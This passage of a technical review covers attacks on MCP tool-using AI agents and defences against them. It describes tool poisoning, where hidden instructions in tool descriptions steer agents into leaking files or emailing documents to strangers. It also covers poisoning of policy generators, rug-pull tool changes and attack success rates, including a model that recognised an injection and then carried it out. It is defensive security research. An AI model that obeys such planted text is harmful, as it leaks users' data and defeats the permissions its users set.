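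Tool poisoning is the use of text in tool metadata to steer the agent's model. The model may follow an instruction in a tool's definition as if it were part of the job, which changes the calls the agent proposes and their arguments. An enforced policy still applies to those calls, so the attacker gets at most what the policy lets the agent do with all its tools. A description can also steer the model without an instruction, by exaggerating a tool's merits until the model prefers it to a rival. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit poisoning.

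A provider can also mislead the model that writes the policy. Text planted in the tool definitions that Progent's generator reads, or in the code comments that AgentBound's generator reads, could cause the model to grant a permission that the task doesn't need. The enforcement software would then correctly apply the policy and let the agent use that permission. Only rules from another source, such as an administrator's ban on emailing documents outside the company, would still stop the agent.

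### How often does tool poisoning work?

The security company Invariant Labs disclosed the attack in April 2025. It showed that hidden instructions in tool descriptions could make Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor leak data, according to Shaikh and Montaruli's *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits the company with naming the family of attacks, which also includes changing a tool after approval and "shadowing", where one tool's description alters how the agent uses another. The first large benchmark, MCPTox, contains 1,348 malicious cases built from 45 real servers. The attacks' success rate varied by agent and reached 72.8% at its highest.

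Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on 32 cases. In each case a user made a harmless request, such as summarising a document, and a tool's description told the model to do something harmful as well. They ran every case five times in an isolated container and counted an attack as successful only if it left physical evidence, such as a new file or a logged network request. The average attack success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. Each model also completed at least 91.8% of the users' requests on average, so most users would have seen nothing wrong.

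Liu and colleagues measured only one defence, a filter based on Llama Guard, which screens text for harmful content. It lowered GPT-4o's rate from 99.7% to 84.4%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 98.0% to 99.8%. The researchers conclude that such filters can be counterproductive, but a rise of 1.8 points is less than one case in 32, so it shows only that the filter didn't help with Gemini. Some agents noticed the damage afterwards and tried to repair it, for instance by restoring a deleted file. The study doesn't report how often this worked, and an agent can't take back a lease it has already sent.

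Newer models resist much better. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models. They connected each model through 11 frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents, and through one plain programming interface. Every agent had an honest server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. An attack succeeded if the agent made a call that served the attacker, such as opening the secret file or contacting the attacker's address. Overall, 22.9% did. These are some of the results by model:

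| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The attacker's server received the secret in only 255 of the 2,113 successes. That count somewhat understates the danger, because about half of the successful calls went to dummy tools on the malicious server, which recorded the call without sending anything on.

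Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 90.0% of the time in the first study and 3.6% in the second, so a large part of the difference between the studies must come from the tests themselves rather than from progress in the models. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the agents did their ordinary work, so a model that rarely calls tools would look safe. That doesn't explain the result for Claude Opus 4.8, which cited the poisoned description in 223 refusals. The scenarios also draw on published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data, and the researchers didn't tailor them to each model, which can make attacks more successful. In a separate experiment on GPT-4o-mini in *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), attack success without a defence rose from 10.3% to 15.5% when software repeatedly rewrote the descriptions.

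A model's vulnerability seems to depend more on how its company trains it than on how capable it is. In the later figures, Anthropic's newer models resisted better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Liu and colleagues argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully, but these figures don't support that as a general rule.

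The frameworks provided very little protection. None of them inspects descriptions, and nine of the 12 set-ups had overall attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, only because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which some of the attacks required. A user's protection therefore depended mostly on the choice of model. Even a model that recognises an attack may carry it out. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

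Scanning descriptions before they reach the model helps a little. A simple pattern-matching scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, but it also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine merely recommended another tool from the same server.

### One server's description and another server's tool

A poisoned tool's description can influence calls to other servers even if the agent never calls that tool, because the host places the definitions from all connected servers in one context.

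Suppose the user has a weather server and a mail server as well as the document server, each running in its own sandbox. When the user asks whether it will rain, the weather server's description steers the model into emailing last year's lease to a stranger.

| Server | What its sandbox allows | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Connecting to a forecasting service | Supplies its tool definitions |
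| Documents | Reading the documents folder | Reads the lease |
| Mail | Connecting to the user's mail provider | Sends an email with the lease attached |

No server exceeds its permissions. The weather server couldn't have read the lease or sent it anywhere, but the model could do both through the other two servers. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The time server that got past AgentBound's container worked in much the same way.

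Controls on individual calls are more likely to stop this attack. A policy written for this one request would not need to allow email. An approval prompt is also more useful here than it was for `convert_pdf`, because the mail tool's description is accurate and the prompt can show the stranger's address. The attack is harder to stop when the request does involve email and the poisoned text changes only the recipient, because the policy then has to restrict the address.

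Shi, Wang and colleagues measured this kind of influence on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They poisoned about 40% of the tools, choosing ones that agents seldom use, and aimed the poisoned text at sensitive tools such as the one that sends money. The attack succeeded in 42 tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The tools belonged to a single application rather than to separate servers, but the mechanism is the same.

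Their defence, Tool-Guard, checks whether each proposed call fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from that request or from earlier results. If a call fails the check, Tool-Guard moves the called tool to a separate list and has the model plan again, once with each list, so that descriptions on one list can't affect the choice of tools on the other. This reduced successful attacks from 42 to two, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 76.3% to 72.2%. On the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard made tasks take about 3.7 times as long.

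### Tracing a call back to its source

A record of tool calls can show that the agent sent an email, but not whether the user's request or a weather tool's description led to it. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify the cause from the model's attention scores, which indicate how heavily the model weighs each part of its context as it produces each word.

1. It divides the context into the user's request, each tool's definition and each earlier result. It divides the proposed call into the tool's name and its arguments.
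2. It discards words that attract high attention whatever the task, an effect of how these models work that says little about influence.
3. For each part of the context, it adds up the squares of the remaining attention scores between that part and the call. Squaring keeps thousands of tiny scores from adding up to a false signal.
4. For every tool T that the agent did not call, it computes a ratio:

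```text
              influence of T on the call
ratio(T) = ---------------------------------
           influence of the user's request
           + influence of the called tool
```

If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard blocks the call and identifies T as the source. In the example, the weather tool would have a high ratio for a call to the mail tool. MindGuard calculates separate ratios for the tool's name and its arguments, so it can also detect an attack that changes only the recipient.

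In tests on MCPTox cases with five open models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them in two modes, the detector classified between 89.0% and 98.8% of calls correctly. When it detected an attack, it named the right tool at least 95.5% of the time. It added less than a second per call. With a strict threshold on Qwen3-8B, it caught 91.2% of poisoned calls and raised no false alarms on 479 calls without any poisoned descriptions in the context. The actual false-alarm rate could still be about 0.6%, which could mean several interruptions a day for a busy agent.

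MindGuard can also correct a policy that relies on wrong information about where a value came from. CaMeL, an earlier defence, records the source of each value in a plan, and one of its rules allows email only to recipients supplied by the user. But CaMeL trusts the planning model, which reads tool descriptions. If an address from a poisoned description ends up in the plan, CaMeL labels it as supplied by the user and allows the email. In a worked example, MindGuard traced the address back to the description and blocked the call.

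This method requires access to the model's internals, so in practice only the company that runs the model or an organisation hosting an open one can use it. The researchers acknowledge that attention isn't a strict measure of cause and that they can't guarantee detection. They also leave out cases where the agent calls the malicious tool itself, arguing that ordinary permission systems readily detect those. That assumption fails for `convert_pdf`, because a policy generated from the tool's description allows it to run.

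### Hostile input to the policy generator

Progent trusts tool definitions, so Shi, Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when those definitions are hostile. In their AgentDojo experiment, they added text to the poisoned descriptions to mislead the policy generators in Progent and in DRIFT, another defence that uses a language model to write its rules. The table gives the results with GPT-4o.

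| Defence | Successful attacks without it, of 97 | Successful attacks with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 31 | 19 | 73.2%, 43.3% |
| DRIFT | 20 | 24 | 76.3%, 68.0% |
| Tool-Guard | 42 | 2 | 76.3%, 72.2% |

The starting figures differ, probably because the researchers wrote separate attack texts for Progent and DRIFT. DRIFT gave no measurable protection. Progent stopped about two-fifths of the attacks. In its developers' own AgentDojo tests, where the hostile text came from tool results, it stopped nearly all attacks.

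This is the most direct evidence available that hostile metadata can weaken a generated policy, but it isn't conclusive. Because Progent blocks by default, its policy must have permitted the attacker's action in all 19 cases. The study recorded those actions but not the policies, so it can't show whether the planted text produced the permission or an ordinary policy would have included it. In 15 of the 19 cases, the attacker wanted a hotel booking during a travel task, and some of those tasks may have needed a booking tool anyway. The set-up also may not have shown Progent at its best. Fewer tasks were completed with Progent in this study, whereas Progent's developers and the *Ajar* study both found little or no such loss with their better policy-writing models.

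Progent's solver checks only updates, because it has no earlier policy to compare the first one with. If hostile text adds a permission to the first policy, that permission takes effect without approval unless the user has chosen to review the policy. Later updates may never remove it. Withholding tool results from the model that decides whether to update the policy doesn't help, because that model still receives the tool definitions.

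*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) recommends that a separate model judge policy updates in isolation from the agent. This would help if hostile text had already misled the agent, but less if the second model reads the same descriptions. Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues, has a stronger safeguard. It lets organisations and users write fixed rules that the software applies before any generated ones. If a fixed rule forbids sending documents to outside addresses, no generated policy can override it, even if a dishonest description misled the model that wrote the policy.

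For generators that read code, the risk is still an inference. No one seems to have published a test of AgentBound's generator on a repository with misleading comments. The nearest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who put misleading names into tools' code to bias a model that writes descriptions from it. The attacks' success rate varied between 44.7% and 67.4% over 15 rounds. A manifest generator has a narrower task because it can only choose from a fixed list, but its model still has to interpret text from the party it is restricting.

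### Do vetted servers make the problem small?

Software makers often answer that users should connect only to servers they trust. Shaikh and Montaruli sent four organisations five reports about unsafe handling of tool data, and the organisations rejected all five. Microsoft replied that the attacker would already have to control an MCP server, and that its documentation for the AutoGen framework describes these servers as trusted. deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, expects users to vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service.

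This is a good answer for a company that writes and runs all its own servers, because its developers have little reason to poison their own descriptions and its security staff can read the code. The success rates above also apply only once someone has connected a hostile server, and none of these studies estimates how often that happens. Careless descriptions are probably the larger problem for such a company, though vetting a supplier's honesty doesn't correct them.

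The answer is weaker for everyone else. The provider of a single unvetted weather server can misuse nine carefully vetted servers, so the vetting has to cover every server the agent connects to. A dishonest provider also tries to deceive reviewers, who may have little to go on for a remote server except the provider's documentation. MCP gives them no procedure to follow. As *Attested Tool-Server Admission* notes, the protocol doesn't specify which servers a host should accept, how sensitive the data it shares with them may be, or which of their tools the agent may use. A review also covers only the version of the server that the reviewer saw.

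## What happens to a generated policy when the tools change?

A generated policy describes the tools as they were when the generator ran. Developers then release new versions and users move on to other work, so even a policy that initially granted only the permissions needed can become out of date. Drift is the widening gap between a policy and least privilege. It has three main causes: a tool changes while its approval stays attached to its name, a generator expands the policy at each release to match whatever the tool now requests, and users add permanent approvals that nobody removes.

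### An approval attached to a name

The document server's allowlist refers to `convert_pdf` only by name, so if the user accepted the rule when the tool converted files on the laptop, the rule still applies after the developer switches to the outside service.

Tool definitions can change too, even during a session, because a server can notify the host that its tool list has changed. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) checked what eight MCP products do when an approved tool starts accepting more inputs. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those asks the user to approve the tool again. VS Code derives a tool's identifier from its name, so the approval still applies after the change, and Claude Code's permission rules also match names. The documentation for the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, doesn't mention asking for approval again.

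One example is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument called `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a rule that allowed certain commands because they were safe in one interpreter now also allowed them in any other interpreter.

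To see how often this happens, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 servers and compared the tool lists of successive releases. They found 1,197 changes to the input schema of an existing tool. In 580 of these, all old calls remained valid, so a developer would normally consider the update compatible. However, 412 of the 580 also let the tool accept something new. Many of these additions were harmless, such as a new way to limit the number of results, but at least 76 changes added or widened an argument that determines what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. The sample wasn't random, and two servers accounted for most of the changes that the researchers' software flagged as risky, so the figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

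If users approve tools by name, a dishonest developer can publish a harmless tool, wait for users to approve it and then change it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes a gradual version, in which a series of small changes makes the tool malicious but no single change raises an alarm.

### A policy that grows with each release

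An obvious fix is to regenerate the policy whenever the server changes. Suppose a generator reads the document server's code at each release, as AgentBound's does, but the host applies the new manifest automatically, without anyone reviewing it. Across these releases, the user keeps doing the same work of finding documents, extracting their text and occasionally deleting one.

| Release | What the developer changed | Granted permissions | Needed permissions |
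|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First version, with local conversion | Read the documents folder; delete from it | Read the documents folder; delete from it |
| 2.0 | Moved conversion to an outside service | As in 1.0, plus connect to the conversion company | As in 1.0 |
| 3.0 | Added tools that import files from anywhere in the home folder and send documents by email | As in 2.0, plus read the whole home folder, read the mail password and connect to a mail service | As in 1.0 |

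Release 1.0 satisfies least privilege exactly. By release 3.0, the server has four permissions that the user's work doesn't require, although each manifest accurately describes the code. Because the tools share one manifest, code in `search_docs` could now read a tax return elsewhere in the home folder and email it to someone.

Keeping the first manifest would have protected the user better, because the container would have blocked the upload in release 2.0. An old approval rule would have let it through. Automatic regeneration therefore removes the main advantage of a sandbox, that new behaviour fails until someone permits it. With the old manifest, however, `convert_pdf` stops working, and the user must accept the upload, stay on release 1.0 or find another converter.

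Human review at each release helps, but the policy can still grow because each addition has a plausible reason, such as better conversion or a convenient way to send a file. A reviewer who compares release 3.0 with release 2.0 sees three new permissions and may never reconsider the existing connection to the conversion company.

Real servers tend to grow, much as Android apps tended to gain permissions over successive versions. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions and found that the average number of tools and parameters increased. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Removals favour regenerating the policy, because a generator that starts afresh will drop permissions that only a deleted tool used, while a person maintaining the policy by hand might forget to remove them.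 The study counted tools and parameters, not permissions, so it doesn't show how much over-privilege this growth would create.

### Approvals that nobody removes

A policy can also come to allow more than is needed while the tools stay the same. Someone who has to convert 30 documents for a tax return may choose "always allow" after the third prompt. The policy still grants that permission after the return is finished, when it is no longer needed.

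How much access the user has granted depends on what the host saves. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes three options for commands: saving the exact command, a prefix that covers every command beginning the same way, or the whole tool. A saved approval for `convert_pdf` could similarly cover anything from one tax document to every document the user ever adds. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed eight coding agents and found that several keep such approvals across tasks and sessions.

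For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle permission requests. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. A generator that learned its rules from a user's past approvals could therefore permanently grant permissions that the user approved only because they were tired of being asked.

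Users can often remove old approvals, but they can easily forget to. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. Most of the five commercial agents it examined did better. But users still have to remember to open the settings page, and *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that usually no mechanism detects when the consent behind a permission has lapsed.

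### How often do registry entries change?

Two studies in 2026 used the official MCP registry to measure change on a larger scale. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July, as it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. For each server, Bharti computed one hash of the whole registry entry and another of the description. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any edit to the data changes it.

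Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions had changed. About three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Because the same servers kept changing, projecting from the daily rate overstates how many entries change in a month. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day, which would compound to 36% in a month if each change affected a different server.

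Updating an audit by re-checking only the servers whose descriptions changed before would miss most new changes. Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes and found that re-checking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the previously listed servers whose descriptions changed later. Servers with an earlier change were riskier, with 13.8% changing again in the second half of the study compared with 2.8% of the others. But only about 5% of servers had an earlier change. Among 1,000 servers, these rates would give about seven changes from the 50 with an earlier change and 27 from the other 950, so re-checking the 50 would miss about four-fifths of the changes.

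New servers make the result worse. They change more often than established ones, have no history to rank, and accounted for roughly half of the servers whose descriptions changed. With new servers included, the ranking caught only about 10% of all the servers that changed. Bharti recommends re-checking any description whose hash changes, about 39 a day across the registry, and periodically checking the full catalogue.

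Each of these descriptions summarizes a whole server in at most 100 characters. They are separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads, so a developer could rewrite every tool definition without changing the summary. An unchanged registry entry is therefore no evidence that a server's tools are unchanged.

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the registry's entire version history in August 2026, covering 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent: the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Most of these servers had only edited their descriptions, which may have made them more accurate. More seriously, 370 servers moved their remote service to a different host under the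 same registry name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a change of hosting company from a takeover.

None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one, so neither study can show how often tool descriptions, schemas or annotations changed. A policy generator also can't get the old definition of `convert_pdf` from the registry to compare with the new one. If the server is a package that runs locally, someone can install the old release and request its tool list, as Ameur and colleagues did. A remote server normally offers only its current definitions, so the host must save a copy when the user approves the tool. Kraishan recommends that the registry store versioned tool definitions, publish the differences between versions and require fresh consent when a server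 moves to another host.

### Comparing a tool's answers with earlier ones

If a tool's code changes but its definition doesn't, a saved copy of the definition won't reveal the change. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such changes by testing the tool's behaviour against a reference recorded when the user admitted the tool.

1. At admission, software generates up to 512 valid test calls for each tool from its input schema, runs them and saves the answers. This version of the tool must be trustworthy.
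2. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers.
3. Before the agent uses the tool later, the software repeats some or all of the test calls and measures how far the new answers differ from the saved ones.
4. If the average difference exceeds a threshold, the software refuses the call.

The researchers tried this on 16 tasks involving four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced each server with an altered copy that had identical tool definitions but sometimes returned wrong results. To identify those results, they sent the agent's calls to the original server as well and compared the answers. The first of three runs gave these figures:

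| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results among the calls they could check | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks that received a wrong result | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Test calls | 0 | 126,428 |

The other two runs were similar. ProbeID refused no calls when the original servers were in place, and the benchmark recorded every task as successful with or without the check. These recorded successes are weak evidence that the refusals did no harm, because the benchmark also recorded success when the agent had received wrong numbers.

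Testing was the larger burden, with about 96 test calls for every call the agent made. A simpler version sent at most 32 test calls per check and counted any difference in an answer as a mismatch. It reduced the total to 8,412 test calls and left 22 wrong results in eight tasks, with 84 refusals. The researchers chose these settings after seeing earlier results, so they would need a new experiment to confirm the reduction.

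All the wrong results that remained in the first run came from two tools. One calculated a property of a stored matrix, but the test calls named matrices that didn't exist, so the original tool and its altered copy returned the same error. For the other, the generator could produce only seven different test calls, and none reached the altered code.

For `convert_pdf`, ProbeID's result would depend on the text the tool returned. If the outside service extracted the text differently, ProbeID might refuse the tool. If the developer kept the local conversion but also sent a copy of the lease elsewhere, the returned text would be identical and ProbeID would accept the tool. Test calls also have effects, so `delete_doc` would have to run on a disposable copy of the documents.

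### What each remedy detects

Most other remedies check the tool's definition for changes or pin its version. The table shows how they handle the same five changes. "Postpones" means the old version keeps running until the user updates it.

| Change | Hash of the description | Hash of the full definition | Version pin | Approval for wider inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded description, local package | Detects | Detects | Postpones | Misses |
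| New argument, local package | Misses | Detects | Postpones | Detects |
| New code behind the same definition, local package | Misses | Misses | Postpones | Misses |
| New code behind the same definition, remote service | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| New version of a library that the package uses | Misses | Misses | Misses unless the user pins the library too | Misses |

If the host ties an approval to a hash, the approval lapses when the hashed data changes. The scanner mcp-scan used to hash only a tool's description, so it gave no warning when Ameur and colleagues added a URL argument to a file-reading tool. Hashing the whole definition would have caught that change, but a hash of the metadata doesn't cover the tool's code. If `convert_pdf` starts uploading files but is still described as converting them locally, the hash of its description stays the same.

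A proposal called ETDI adds a developer's signature and a version number to each tool definition. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), any functional change requires a new signature and fresh authorisation from the user. This would cover the change to `convert_pdf` if the developer declared it. The signature lets the host verify who signed the definition, but not whether the code behind a remote service has changed.

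Pinning a package to one version stops the developer's next release from running automatically, but it also delays security fixes and may keep less constant than the user expects. Chen and colleagues repeated the same test calls to 59 tools on 16 published servers for eleven weeks, and seven tools returned different answers although their recorded versions had not changed. Three of the seven reported the weather, so their answers were expected to change, and one recommended pages from an online documentation service. The other three returned different error messages after a reinstallation, apparently because it had brought in a newer version of a library. None of these changes was evidence of malice. But if `convert_pdf` is a small local program that sends files to a web service, pinning the program does not stop the service from changing what it does with them.

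Showing the user only what changed makes each review shorter but doesn't reduce the number of reviews. A notice that `execute_command` now accepts `shell` is easier to judge than a full list of tools, but the host can report only differences in the data it compares.

Ameur and colleagues reduce that number by asking only when a tool's possible inputs increase. If V is the set of calls that the old definition accepts and V′ is the set that the new one accepts, an update is compatible when V ⊆ V′, because every old call still works. Their rule checks roughly the reverse, V′ ⊆ V, and also looks for changed default values. If the new definition accepts nothing extra, the approval carries over. They counted how often each rule would have required fresh approval of an existing tool in their collection of releases:

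| When the host asks again | Fresh approvals | Compatible but wider updates accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| An update that isn't clearly compatible | 617 | 412 |
| A possible increase in accepted inputs | 645 | 0 |

Asking about increases is only slightly more burdensome than checking compatibility, and it catches every update that widens a schema. The researchers concede that 645 questions in 21 months could still lead people to approve without reading, and the host would also have to ask about 907 newly added tools. Because the rule ignores descriptions and allows narrower schemas without asking, a developer could hide new behaviour in an update that removes an argument. A full hash would have triggered a question about that update.

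The rule also misses the upload by `convert_pdf`, since the tool takes the same file path in both releases. Applying the same comparison to manifests generated from code could catch it, because release 2.0 adds an outgoing connection. Browsers similarly disable an extension when an update adds a permission. For an agent, the comparison requires access to the server's code and a generator that finds the new connection, so it doesn't help with a remote service.

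Expiry removes old approvals whether or not the tool has changed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends continuous validation and automatic revocation of permissions, and some cloud systems already identify unused permissions for removal. A host could delete the "always allow" rule for `convert_pdf` after a month without use, which would end the grant left over from the tax return. Users would then have to reapprove legitimate tools they rarely use. Frequently used grants would not expire, so someone who converts a document every week would keep the approval through all three releases.

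## What did Android's permission manifests show?

Android has required developers to declare their apps' permissions since 2008, so researchers have had many years to study what developers declare, how the declarations change and whether users read them. Since 2022, Google's app store has also required apps to have a privacy label, but the phone enforces only the permissions.

### How the manifest works

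Each Android app runs in its own sandbox and can normally reach only its own files. A developer who wants the app to use anything else lists the matching permissions in a file named `AndroidManifest.xml`. Suppose the developer of `convert_pdf` released a phone app that photographs paper documents and turns them into text. Its manifest would include these lines:

```xml
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.CAMERA" />
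<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.INTERNET" />
```

The names come from a list that Android defines, which had 134 entries in version 2.2. Normal permissions cover functions that could annoy the user, such as changing the wallpaper. Dangerous permissions cover private data and anything that costs money. Android reserves a third group almost entirely for apps that come with the phone.

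The manifest restricts the app because the permission checks happen outside the app. When an app asks for the phone's location, the request goes to a separate system process, which refuses it if the app lacks the permission. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, explain that an app could bypass checks inside its own process by contacting the system process directly. For network connections, the core of the operating system checks the permission.

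The user also has to consent. Before Android 6 (2015), users saw the whole list when they installed an app and had to accept all of it or cancel. Developers still list permissions in the manifest, but according to Y-Security's *Android Platform APIs*, the system now grants the less sensitive ones automatically and asks the user about the others while the app is running. The permissions are coarse. `INTERNET` covers every address, so the scanning app could send a photographed lease to any company without exceeding its manifest.

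### Why a third of apps asked for too much

To find out whether developers followed least privilege, Felt and colleagues built a program called Stowaway, which compares an app's manifest with its code.

1. The researchers altered Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then ran generated tests on the system's functions. The tests revealed permission requirements for 1,259 functions, while Google's documentation listed them for only 78.
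2. Stowaway reads an app's compiled code and finds the system functions it calls.
3. It looks up the permissions for those functions, which gives the largest set the app could need.
4. It flags any permission in the manifest that falls outside this set.

The researchers ran Stowaway on 940 apps from late 2010, most of them popular and free. Of the 795 apps whose code it could fully analyse in the automated test, 32.7% requested at least one permission they didn't use. Correcting for the false alarms the researchers found by hand lowers this to about 30%. The excess was usually small. Of the flagged apps, 56% had one unnecessary permission and only 6% had more than four.

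Many of the extra requests came from confusion. An app needs no permission to open the phone's own camera app and receive the finished picture, but 81% of the apps that unnecessarily requested `CAMERA` did this. Other developers confused the permission for checking the network with the one for checking the Wi-Fi connection, copied wrong advice from message boards, or left in a permission they had used only for testing.

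Developers also had a reason to request permissions they didn't need deliberately. Android wouldn't install an update automatically if it requested more permissions than the previous version, so asking for everything at the start avoided an interruption later. Felt and colleagues didn't measure how many developers did this. The rule that Ameur and colleagues propose for agents would create the same incentive, because a host asks again only if a tool might accept more inputs than before. A developer could avoid the question by defining `convert_pdf` very broadly in its first release.

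Stowaway compares the permissions an app declares with those its code uses, not with what the user needs. If the scanning app copied the user's contacts to a server abroad, Stowaway would not flag it as long as the manifest listed access to contacts and the internet. The share of apps with more access than their users needed must therefore have been at least as high as Stowaway's figure, and was probably higher. A generator that writes manifests from code, as AgentBound's does, should avoid most of the mistakes Felt and colleagues describe, but it would also list access to contacts for the scanning app, because the app's code uses it.

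### How requests grew

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) traced 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years. The apps added 857 permissions and removed 183. Changes in Android itself accounted for only 14 of the additions, so nearly all of the growth came from developers' own decisions. About two-thirds of the increases included at least one dangerous permission.

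An app may add permissions because its new features need them, so Wei and colleagues ran Stowaway on every version to check for excess ones. They classified 44.8% of the apps as over-privileged. Of all the apps, 25.2% were over-privileged throughout and 19.6% became so later. Another 11.6% started out over-privileged but lost their excess permissions.

The 44.8% may be too high. Felt and colleagues had built Stowaway's map for Android 2.2, and many of the later versions used functions that Android 2.2 didn't have. For example, Android added support for near-field communication, the short-range radio used in contactless payments, after 2.2, and its permission was one of those that most often made apps over-privileged. Unless Wei and colleagues updated the map, Stowaway could have flagged that permission as unneeded in apps that used it. The count of additions and removals doesn't have this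 problem, because it comes directly from the manifests.

These were also successful apps that their developers had updated for years. Taylor and Martinovic (2016) took a snapshot of the whole store every three months for a year and counted only dangerous permissions. In each three-month period, 13.8% of the updated apps, or roughly 30,000, asked for more of them.

### Who read the requests?

A list of permissions shown at installation protects only people who read and understand it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, the researchers watched people install a coupon app and then asked what had been on the previous screen. Of the 24 people they could assess, four had looked at the permissions,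 ten knew that the screen listed permissions but hadn't looked, and ten had never noticed them.

People were worse at understanding permissions than at paying attention to them. Only eight of 302 people correctly answered all three of the survey's multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one. About half of the answers contained at least one correct choice.

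The laboratory participants also had to say whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 were right, which is no better than guessing. To rule out secret texting, they had to know that Android has a separate permission for sending texts and notice that the app's list didn't include it. Many assumed that access to the internet or to "phone calls" was enough to let an app send texts.

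Some people paid less attention to the permission warnings because they saw them so often. Three of the ten who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. Users saw warnings for about 90% of apps, and one participant had stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it.

The lists were still useful to a minority. Five of the 25 participants sometimes paid attention to permissions and could explain most of them, and five people convincingly described refusing to install an app because of the permissions it requested. Six had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues suggest that a few expert readers could protect everyone else by writing such reviews. A published manifest for an MCP server could help in the same way, even if most users never read it.

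### What prompts at run time improved

Android's designers had apps request permissions at installation because they expected people who saw too many prompts to start clicking "OK" on all of them. Felt and colleagues found that most people dismissed the installation screen just as readily. They also found that someone installing an app can't tell which feature a permission is for.

Asking while the app runs addresses this. If the scanning app requests the camera just after the user presses "scan", the reason is obvious, but a request while the user is reading a saved document may mean something is wrong. Users can also refuse one permission without giving up the whole app. Felt and colleagues had advised against offering individual choices until people understood permissions better, because extra decisions wouldn't give people more control if they didn't understand what they were deciding.

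Later research suggests that the problem persisted. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, a 2024 study of privacy labels by Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, cites earlier work on run-time prompts in which most users couldn't accurately work out what each group of permissions allowed. It also cites an experiment in which people were more likely to refuse a request that came with a detailed description of the data involved. Better information can evidently change people's decisions, but a higher refusal rate alone doesn't show that the decisions were better.

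### Does the description explain the permissions?

If users can't judge a list of permissions, software might be able to check whether the app's description gives a reason for each one. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that looks for sentences explaining why an app needs permission to use contacts, the calendar or the microphone. The program breaks each sentence into actions and things, then compares these with what Android's programming documentation associates with the permission. "Share the yoga exercise with your friends via email" would count as a reason to read contacts, although it doesn't include the word "contacts".

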